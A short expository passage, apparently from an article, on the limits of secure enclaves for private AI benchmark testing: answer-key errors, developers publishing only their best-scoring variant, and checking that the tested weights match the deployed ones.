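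The method could be very useful for elementary outputs, because writing and checking several thousand questions about signs or shelves takes a lot of work, and a tester who can keep them secret can reuse them on the next version. But an enclave can't make the questions representative or correct a wrong answer key. Nor does it prevent a company from testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one developer tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before choosing which to publish. Encryption also doesn't show that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use, so someone still has to confirm that.
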